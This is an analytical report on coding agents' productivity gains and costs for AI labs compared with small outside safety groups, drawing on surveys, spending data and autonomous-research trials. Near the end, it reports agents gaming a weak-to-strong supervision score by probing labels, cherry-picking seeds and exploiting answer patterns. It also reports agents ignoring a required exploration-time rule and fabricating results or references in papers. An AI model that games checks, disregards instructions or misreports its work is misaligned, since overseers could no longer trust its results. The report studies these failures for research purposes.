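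The study estimates time spent with AI from timestamps. It divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts each window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counts only once, even if the person was talking to several agents. The measure is rough because a single short message counts as ten minutes of work, while ten minutes of reading the agent's code without typing counts as none.

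GPT-4o condensed the transcripts while keeping the code changes intact. GPT-5 then identified which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same result without AI. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero in this estimate, as did time that people spent setting up their agents. If someone spent an hour on a feature and then rejected it, the hour counted in the denominator of the speed-up ratio, the time spent with AI, but added nothing to the numerator, the estimated time without it.

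The author compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members supplied 26 for their own transcripts, and one person made the other eight from the resulting code changes and issues alone. The judge was usually within a factor of two or three of the human figure, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83 on a log scale. The author considers this good enough to distinguish savings of 1x, 10x and 100x, but it is too rough to distinguish 3x from 4x.

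| Staff member | Time savings factor | Hours a day with Claude Code | Average main agents running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.62 | 11.32 | 2.32 |
| B | 6.34 | 4.05 | 1.52 |
| C | 5.08 | 3.87 | 1.40 |
| D | 3.90 | 1.98 | 1.17 |
| E | 3.33 | 2.99 | 1.19 |
| F | 3.15 | 3.19 | 1.26 |
| G | 2.11 | 1.26 | 1.05 |

With statistical uncertainty included, the factors range from about 1.5 to about 13. The high end comes from one person, staff member A, who often has more than ten terminal sessions open and writes detailed plans and checks in advance so that agents can sometimes run alone for one to three hours. In A's most extreme session, A sent two messages and an agent evaluated 23 software tools against a specification, which the judge thought would take a person 13 hours.

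People who ran more agents at once had higher speed-up factors, so the author suggests that trials of one task at a time may miss part of the benefit. But seven people are too few to separate the effect of running more agents from that of working longer hours or choosing different tasks.

### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

The author believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower than the time savings factor, partly because the judge seems to overestimate task times. In most of the 34 checks, it gave a longer time than the human did. Several staff members also estimated their own savings for a few days, and every estimate was below the study's central figure for that person. The judge tends to count a task as successful if the user quits the session. It also compares specialists with a generic engineer, who would have been slower at the specialists' usual tasks.

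That last bias could be reversed in a group without engineers. If a researcher would need a month to build something that an experienced engineer could build in a week, a comparison with the engineer understates how much time the agent saves the researcher.

The staff member who assessed eight code changes said three and a half of them would never have happened without AI. Those changes accounted for about 47% of that person's estimated time without AI. Any Cadillac tasks among them would inflate the speed-up factor.

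Finally, the transcripts cover only the tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code. The author imagines a researcher who spends four hours coding with a time savings factor of 4 and another four hours in meetings, where AI doesn't help at all. The author puts the overall uplift at 2.5x. This takes the length of the working day as fixed. In four hours, the researcher does coding that used to take 16, and the meetings bring the total to 20 hours of old-style work in an eight-hour day:

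(4 × 4 + 4) / 8 = 2.5

If the tasks are fixed instead, the answer is smaller. The researcher's old day contained four hours of coding and four of meetings. The coding now takes one hour and the meetings still take four, so the same tasks take five hours:

8 / (1 + 4) = 1.6

The bound is "soft" because a person could in principle save even more time on work the transcripts leave out, such as writing with a chatbot. The author doubts that the seven METR staff did.

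The study is still some of the best evidence that agents save time at a safety organisation outside the labs. It can't show whether the relative gap has changed, because no lab has published the same calculation for its own staff, though the author invites AI companies to do so.

### Speed and value

The 2.5 and the 1.6 are both correct, but neither measures how much more valuable the researcher's work has become. METR (2026) separates three measures of uplift that people often confuse. Let t<sub>j</sub> be the time that task j takes without AI and t′<sub>j</sub> the time it takes with AI. Let x<sub>j</sub> be the number of times someone did the task before AI and x′<sub>j</sub> the number now. Then

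uplift on old tasks = Σ t<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub> / Σ t′<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>

uplift on new tasks = Σ t<sub>j</sub>x′<sub>j</sub> / Σ t′<sub>j</sub>x′<sub>j</sub>

Uplift in value is the factor by which a person would have to extend their working time without AI to produce something as valuable as what they produce with it. Under simplifying assumptions, it lies between the uplift measured on old tasks and the uplift measured on new tasks. The old-task measure is too low because it ignores the benefit of shifting towards work that AI has made faster. The new-task measure is too high because it counts the full time that work would have taken without AI, even though people would never have spent that long on it. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the underlying model, in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value.

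The next table applies this to someone who originally spent half the day coding. Like METR's examples, it assumes that value is the square root of the product of coding output and other output. The first and third rows come from METR, and the others use the same formulas.

| Speed-up of coding | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
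| 4x | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 5x | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 10x | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.50 |

When agents make coding twice as fast, different measures of the productivity gain give similar figures. When they make it ten times as fast, the highest figure is three times the lowest, so a vague question about productivity can get very different answers. The ranking of the measures can also change if people misjudge which tasks AI speeds up, as the developers in the 2025 trial did.

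This matters especially for a group that could not run a certain kind of experiment before. Its researchers might say "forever" if asked how long the work would have taken without AI. METR gives the example of an academic who now spends 10% of the week building a website that would once have taken 30 times as long. That alone raises the academic's average speed-up to 3.9 (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website hardly matters. The average would be the same if the 10% went on an equally sped-up training pipeline that made a new study possible, even though only the pipeline would be an absolute gain worth having.

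Data from software companies suggest that much of the work agents add is of this new kind. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a company case study, staff described using agents largely for exploration, for tasks they would otherwise have put off, and for work in unfamiliar code or technologies. Small safety groups seem to need similar help, although a company employee working in an unfamiliar area can usually ask a colleague who knows it.

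More code doesn't reliably lead to more finished work. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of records from over 700 software companies up to March 2026. After companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, but the rate at which they completed tracked tasks and features did not change significantly. Submitted changes took 49% longer to merge, and reviewers asked for revisions nearly twice as often.

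A team of two or three may avoid this queue because the person who writes the code also decides whether to use it. But then no one else checks the code, and the person who wrote it may not understand it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study with students, coding agents raised productivity but let people finish tasks without understanding the code. That makes silent errors in research software harder to catch.

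Personal estimates of time saved also leave out the time other people lose. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 55% of respondents to one question said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. The hours they reported saving didn't account for this time.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 other researchers. It asked about speed and value separately. One question about value was how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

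The median gain in speed was 3x, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR asked one of the value questions about three dates. Respondents estimated a gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

One would expect the gap between speed and value if people use AI for extra, less important tasks, but METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. The answers about value were also inconsistent in ways METR had not predicted. It expected people to ask for more copies than months, since several people need to coordinate, but this did not clearly happen. Respondents may have found the questions hard.

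METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any subgroup it studied. METR leans slightly towards the explanation that its staff corrected their estimates towards the truth because they knew about the 2025 trial, in which case everyone else's answers are too high. It also considers that staff may have overcorrected, or that their work may offer fewer opportunities to benefit. If the last explanation is right, other safety nonprofits with similar work may also gain less.

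The results may also be skewed, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Academics were the largest occupational group in the survey, but METR gives no separate figure for them in its discussion of subgroups. It reports higher gains among startup workers and among people who used AI more or had more experience with it. Even a figure for academics would cover many fields besides AI safety. The survey is evidence of a moderate absolute gain among technical workers in general, but it does not show whether safety researchers outside the labs share it.

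### Self-reports from inside the labs

METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which is a question about speed. If so, the median of about 4 in Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll is more comparable to METR's speed median of 3 than to its value median of up to 2. Because the surveys differ in wording and sampling, the difference between 3 and 4 is very weak evidence that people inside labs gain more.

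In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

More recent self-reports are far higher. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. The figure comes from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and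 individual gains are different from a speed-up of the whole company.

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Under the rule that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, a true uplift of 12 with fixed compute would make research 3.9 times as fast (12<sup>0.55</sup>), which is above that range. The comparison is loose because only some staff use the newest model and the rule covers only algorithms. Still, METR's estimate fits an uplift of 3 or 4 better than one of 12.

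OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, rather than asking for a multiplier. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, the first answer implies an uplift of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of about 1.3 would make up for losing 30% of the compute. These choices are hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues, so the true value could well be higher. But the answers suggest that lab researchers value agents much less than their estimates of their own speed would imply.

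One small piece of evidence concerns safety work specifically. OpenAI also asked specialists where the main ideas behind two of its recent models had come from. Post-training and safety researchers credited all of them to people, with AI helping to carry them out, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This is consistent with agents replacing engineering labour more than research judgement, but the evidence comes from a single lab's staff describing their own work.

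None of these studies compares safety researchers outside labs with those inside. Some of the necessary data may already exist. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic showed METR internal surveys of uplift broken down by team. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

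Publishing a figure for Anthropic's safety teams would reveal much less about how to train a better model. METR has recommended repeating its survey inside AI companies, which would allow a comparison if outside safety researchers answered the same value questions in the same month. The surveys would also need to record which models each group used, because the staff who reported a twelvefold gain had a model that nobody outside Anthropic could buy.

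## How much labs and outside researchers use and spend on coding agents

A company can measure how much its staff use coding agents far more easily than how much the agents help. Providers charge by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes, so every session has a price. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on their researchers' use in 2026. These figures are self-reported, but they give a rough idea of what a small safety group would have to spend to match a lab's use.

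### OpenAI's spending per researcher

By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using over $600 of inference (the computing a model does to produce its output) a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. OpenAI valued this use in September 2026 at API prices, the rates outside developers pay to run its models from their own software.

"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures also miss some agent use because the tools change quickly. The median for people who run experiments all day is probably higher.

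Nearly all of this use is recent. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, puts median spending at $14 a day in late March. In November, OpenAI published figures for October, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives the September figures.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | not given |
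| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The research institute Epoch AI fitted a trend to the data and found that use has recently been doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). This is consistent with the table, where the median quadrupled in about two months.

The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by OpenAI staff and academics (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues).

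Agents' running time less than doubled while the median researcher's spending quadrupled. OpenAI counts eight hours of a running agent as one agent-workday. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, and iXBT reports 5.7 per researcher in the November figures. The comparison is loose because it sets a figure for the whole organisation beside a median. But an hour of agent time seems to have become more expensive, perhaps because staff switched to a newer model, so the dollar figures may overstate how much extra work the agents did.

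By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four coding agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16, counting agents that other agents started. Johnston and colleagues found that just over 10% of Codex users in general managed three or more at once at some point in a week. Their data end in June, so part of the difference is due to timing.

### Anthropic's agents and the share that works on safety

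In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The count doesn't include how many people were directing the agents or what the agents cost, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's spending per researcher. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will let embedded evaluators from several outside organisations monitor metrics like this one.

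Most of those agents were probably not doing safety research, the work that matters for the engineering gap. Anthropic reports that in one week of July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on people than on compute.

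If the agents were split the same way as the AI-driven compute, about 3,600 of the 30,000 would have been working on safety. This is a crude estimate, since one agent may use far more compute than another. For comparison, a group of five people who each ran four agents would have 20.

OpenAI also increased the documented working time of its Safety and Alignment area by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other work. In absolute terms, this was the largest increase of any of its major research areas. The added staff widens the relative gap between OpenAI and small safety groups even if agents help everyone equally.

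### The cost of matching a lab from outside

At $600 a day for 250 working days, an outside group would pay $150,000 a year per researcher, or $750,000 for a team of five. At October's median of $2,400 a day, the same team would pay $3 million. In late March, the team could have matched OpenAI's median researcher for $17,500 a year.

Multiplying the median by five also understates what a typical team of five at OpenAI uses, because a few people use so much. In August, a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and another four tenths used at least $600. Even if everyone else had used nothing, the average would have been

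0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940 a day

Five average users would therefore cost at least $1.175 million a year.

Few groups need to spend at the labs' rate. In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine agents carried out a safety research project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the total at 800 hours of agent work and about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. Matching one OpenAI researcher's agent use for a year would cost $150,000, enough for eight such projects. A small group with two or three good questions a year could base its budget on the cost of those projects rather than on labs' daily spending.

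OpenAI doesn't pay API prices for its own use, because those prices include a margin over the cost of running the models. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent $4 billion on inference compute. If the same ratio applied to internal use, inference priced at $600 on the API would cost OpenAI about $400, and a year of it would cost $100,000 instead of $150,000. The estimate covers all of OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, which many people use for free, so the margin on API sales may be wider. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* quotes OpenAI as saying that one of its models helped reduce serving costs by 20%.

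This accounting leaves out opportunity cost, though. Compute that runs a researcher's agents can't serve customers or train models at the same time. If a lab is short of compute, those other uses may be worth nearly as much as the API price, or more.

Outsiders can also pay less than the list price by subscribing to a plan with a flat monthly fee and a usage limit. At an illustrative $200 a month, a plan costs $2,400 a year, which is what OpenAI's median researcher used in a single day in October. A plan saves money if the tokens it allows would cost more at API prices, but heavy users run into the limits. TechRadar's *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* reports that 79% of nearly 1,200 professional developers surveyed had hit a usage limit in the middle of a task in the previous three months, and some 45% were spending $20 or more a month of their own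 money on AI tools. BairesDev, the software company that ran the survey, has a commercial interest in the subject, but a limit that interrupts one task is still an obstacle to running four agents all day.

Donated access is free while it lasts. For example, Anthropic offered accounts on Claude Max, one of its paid plans, to social scientists who joined a study. When a donation ends, a group that relies on it must pay for access itself or scale back its work.

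Using a cheaper model is a more dependable way to save money. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it cost twice as much per token as Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. Open-weight models can be cheaper still, since any company can host them and competition pushes the price towards the cost of the hardware. A group that already has GPUs can run one itself, but it then can't use those GPUs for experiments. The saving disappears if a weaker agent makes mistakes that take a researcher days to find.

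These savings multiply, so a team of five that chose a model at half the price and used a quarter as many tokens per person as OpenAI's median researcher did in August would pay about $94,000 a year instead of $750,000. That is still a serious expense for a nonprofit, but it is closer to the cost of an employee than to the budget of an organisation.

### How widely outsiders use agents

Businesses outside the labs have increased their use much more slowly. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company, increased their spending on tokens by just 1.5% across August and September and by another 1.65% in October. Prices per token fell by 21% in October, so these customers were using more tokens, but their use grew far less than that of OpenAI's researchers, whose median spending quadrupled over roughly the same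 months.

Ramp's economists also concluded that employees still start and supervise most business AI use during working hours. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments, whereas agents that worked without supervision would keep going at weekends.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found faster growth in demand for the strongest models. Business users sent them 3.5 times as many requests per person in late November 2026 as in late April. A single request can lead to anything from a short answer to hours of agent work, so this figure isn't directly comparable with dollars or tokens. Still, it suggests that spending on Ramp grew slowly partly because prices fell.

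The best evidence on academics comes from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), which surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists that February and March. Although 81% had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists and 25% among political scientists, but 6% or less in public health, education and communication. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents every week, more than twice the rate among tenured professors.

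Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use coding agents, and people with typically male names used them at more than twice the rate of people with typically female names. These differences were larger than those in overall AI use. If safety academics follow the same pattern, agents could increase inequality among small groups while helping the best-placed ones keep up with labs.

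Survey respondents also reported what they had produced in the previous six months. Compared with others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, agent users had started about 10% more empirical projects and posted about 75% more working papers. They had also submitted more grant proposals, but not more journal papers. Papers take a long time to reach a journal, so it may be too early to see an increase, or agents may help more with starting projects than with finishing them.

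None of this establishes that agents caused the extra output. People chose whether to use agents, and those who try new tools early may already have been more productive. The timing also makes a large effect doubtful. Discussion of Claude Code among researchers took off in late December 2025, so many users had probably had agents for only part of the six months, and working papers posted in that period often came from projects that began much earlier. It would be odd for agents to increase finished working papers by 75% but new projects by only 10%, whereas people who were already prolific could easily show that pattern.

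Anthropic also sells the agent that 86% of the users in its survey relied on. The offer of Claude Max accounts probably attracted people curious about AI, but researchers who already paid for one had less reason to sign up. The survey is part of a larger study that includes a randomised experiment, which gives some researchers access to Claude Code. Random assignment would remove the bias from researchers choosing for themselves whether to use agents. The experiment was still running when Anthropic published the survey on 27 May 2026.

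Safety researchers probably use agents more than social scientists do. Many of them write machine-learning software every day and follow new models closely, whereas some of the survey's respondents may rarely open a command line. The survey counted only command-line agents, so it missed people who used desktop apps instead. Safety researchers also publish mainly at conferences and online, so the lack of extra journal submissions is weak evidence about their output. But a safety researcher may still have to wait for a GPU after an agent has finished the code, whereas social scientists can often analyse a dataset on a laptop.

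### Whether heavier use means more research

OpenAI's median researcher used about 170 times as much inference in October as in late March, but nobody at the company claims that research sped up by nearly that much. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind usage because people spend a growing share of their effort on tasks that agents do badly, and because compute also limits research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown a great deal.

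OpenAI's survey of what staff would give up to keep their agents implied an uplift of about 1.7, which gives a way to estimate how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose that $14 a day gives no uplift and that uplift then follows a simple power law:

U = (daily spending / $14)<sup>a</sup>

If U is 1.7 at $2,400 a day, *a* is about 0.1, and each doubling of spending adds about 7% to a researcher's output. If U is instead 3, the median gain in speed that METR's survey respondents reported, *a* is about 0.21, and each doubling adds 16%. By this arithmetic, a group that spent a tenth as much per researcher as OpenAI would get between 61% and 80% as much output from each of them, if they were otherwise equal.

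The formula is only a rough guide. It overstates the benefit of extra spending because it attributes the whole gain to spending, although the models also improved between March and October. These estimates would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for a lab's heavy use to produce a proportional amount of research.

When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. The gap between the two speedups should be smaller for a group whose experiments fit on a few GPUs.

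The returns also depend on the task. According to the November figures, OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but in only 35% of attempts to launch training runs. Their success rate was 29% for building environments to train and evaluate models, and 25% for writing software to serve models. Small safety groups rarely need to write serving software, but they build evaluation environments very often. The rates also depend on which tasks people gave the agents, and those tasks may have become harder as the agents improved.

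A person still has to notice when an agent has failed. OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Sixteen agents working at once can need help more often than one researcher can give it, and a small group has nobody else to step in. The most expensive kind of use is therefore a poor model for small groups, even when they can afford it.

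Cheaper uses of agents may help small groups more. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This freed OpenAI's specialists to do other work. A small group without an engineer may never have had anyone to ask. For a tiny fraction of $600 a day, an agent that can explain why a training run crashed could save an experiment that the group would otherwise have abandoned.

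## What agents achieved when they ran research projects on their own

In 2026, several teams gave agents nearly all of a research project, from the first hypothesis to the final write-up, and then examined the results. A small safety group would rarely work this way, because its researchers want to stay involved, but taking people out of the middle of a project makes it easier to see which parts still need them.

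### Two unpublished research questions

An agent may simply look up the answer to a research question if that answer has already been published. To avoid this, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. The agents never saw the papers, and the original authors graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference.

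One question, about safety, came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Language models have fairly stable habits of behaviour, or personas, which affect traits such as how readily they cheat during training. The agent had to find out whether changing a model's parameters could control separate traits of its persona. The other question came from a team at the University of Toronto and elsewhere that studied models that make predictions from tables of data. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the data they were trained on. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change in harmless ways.

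Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each had $3,000 for model use, plus GPU credits, its own virtual machine and full web access. The agents could delegate work to other agents and request reviews from AI tools, including one that saw only the finished paper. Their instructions contained general advice about research but no hints about either question.

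People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw that crashed sessions, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers because the first versions were incomprehensible. The bug was the only technical obstacle the agents couldn't overcome themselves. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of GPU-hours. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. Beforehand, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators, and most expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

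The original authors still rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

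### Why good engineering produced bad papers

Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked, and gave up on them when the results were weak. They began with their most ambitious ideas, so each rejection left them with less interesting ideas. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper about why they had failed.

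A researcher in that position might have started again with better data. The agents had the time and money to do so, since each spent no more than about 40% of its budget for model use. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

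The agents also failed to follow some instructions. Kirgis and colleagues set a minimum time for exploration because agents in earlier trial runs had committed to an approach too soon, but the agents acknowledged the rule and then ignored it. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them from NeurIPS.

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent improved on the earlier run by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but its experiments were still too small. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

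Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Still, bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the scores were far below the threshold for acceptance and the agents' own reviewers made many of the same criticisms. It is less clear whether the failure will last. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

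The result is more encouraging for a small safety group than two rejections suggest, because a supervising researcher could have told the persona agent on the first day to use an established set of personality traits instead of picking its own. Giving that advice would have taken minutes, while the engineering would have taken a person far longer. A small group would most want to know how much a few such corrections would have helped, but the study didn't test this.

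### What 117 cheap papers contained

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied many more papers on a much smaller budget. They gave three coding agents 13 topics in computer science, including interpretability and privacy, and had each agent write three papers per topic. The agents chose their own questions and received only short, general guidelines. The 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total, or roughly $9 each.

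An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers about the same as human submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, but it could barely tell good papers from bad ones. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, and a sample of the human submissions, weighted to match the conference's acceptance rate, averaged 5.42. The reviewer's average scores for accepted and rejected human papers differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points for ICLR's human reviewers.

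Zhang and colleagues then had all three agents review every paper, giving them access to the code, logs and results. The researchers also checked the papers against those files themselves.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with access to the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
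| Papers whose results or methods didn't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false or inaccurate references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with experiments too small for their purpose | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

None of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. One paper by Claude Code claimed to cover 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. Kimi Code wrote made-up scores into the code for one paper and generated "results" by adding random variation to them. Codex invented much less, partly because it attempted less. It described many of its papers as pilot studies.

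These problems are hard to detect from the manuscript alone, so a small group that delegates an experiment to an agent needs someone to compare the text with the result files. This is tedious but doesn't take much expertise.

Fabrication may also be easier to fix than poor judgement. Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in their agents' final papers. Subagents had misreported results five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues also used a newer model and spent over a hundred times as much on each paper, so the double-checking may not be the only reason the final papers had no invented results.

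### Whether more GPUs would have helped

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on a single RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. They then gave Codex eight much more powerful H100s and had it repeat the eight topics that needed a GPU. The average score with access to the files fell from 4.50 to 4.26. Scores rose on three topics, stayed the same on one and fell on four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute is not the bottleneck.

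This is good evidence that Codex couldn't use the extra hardware effectively. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper in the main runs, the fewest of the three agents. If an agent tests only one small model on one dataset, eight H100s produce the answer sooner but don't make it more convincing. The agents in the Kirgis study also left compute unused, and their reviewers complained mainly about the choice of experiments.

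The rerun is weak evidence that compute doesn't limit research in general, because it covered only the most cautious agent, with 24 papers on each type of hardware and rather noisy scores. Zhang and colleagues also kept to the original budget, so they did not test better hardware together with a larger budget. Claude Code's experiments were too small in 33% of its papers on GPU topics, but in only 13% of those on topics that needed no GPU. This may be because memory limits and unstable training make GPU experiments harder to run.

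When a researcher at a small safety group designs a good experiment, the agent's poor planning matters less than it does when the agent works unsupervised, and the lack of GPUs may matter more. Even with a careful design, the group can't realistically retrain all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model on a single workstation GPU.

### A safety problem with a score

Agents do much better when they can measure their progress with a number. The clearest example is Anthropic's April 2026 demonstration, whose nine agents cost about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes how it worked.

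The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for the difficulty people would have in supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model acts as the teacher and labels examples, making many mistakes. The aim is to train a larger, stronger model using only those labels and whatever it already knows, and still get it to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The study measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

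PGR = (A<sub>method</sub> − A<sub>weak</sub>) / (A<sub>strong</sub> − A<sub>weak</sub>)

Here A<sub>weak</sub> is the weak teacher's accuracy, A<sub>strong</sub> is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and A<sub>method</sub> is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method under test. For example, if the teacher scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% with correct labels and 75% with the method, the PGR is 0.75.

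The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two researchers on the study spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, with 800 hours of combined work.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the two people tuned known ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. They achieved far more than the two people, at about the same cost. Anthropic paid researchers $150 an hour in a later study, and at that rate two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800.

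People still made important contributions. They chose the problem, built the tests and worked out when the agents were cheating. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, calls proposing directions "the only meaningful role a human played", but this understates the other contributions.

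### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a set of maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it did not need the teacher. On coding problems, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed one answer at a time, resubmitted, and worked out the correct label from whether the score went up.

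Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to cheat on but predicted none of these tricks. When they patched the tests, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

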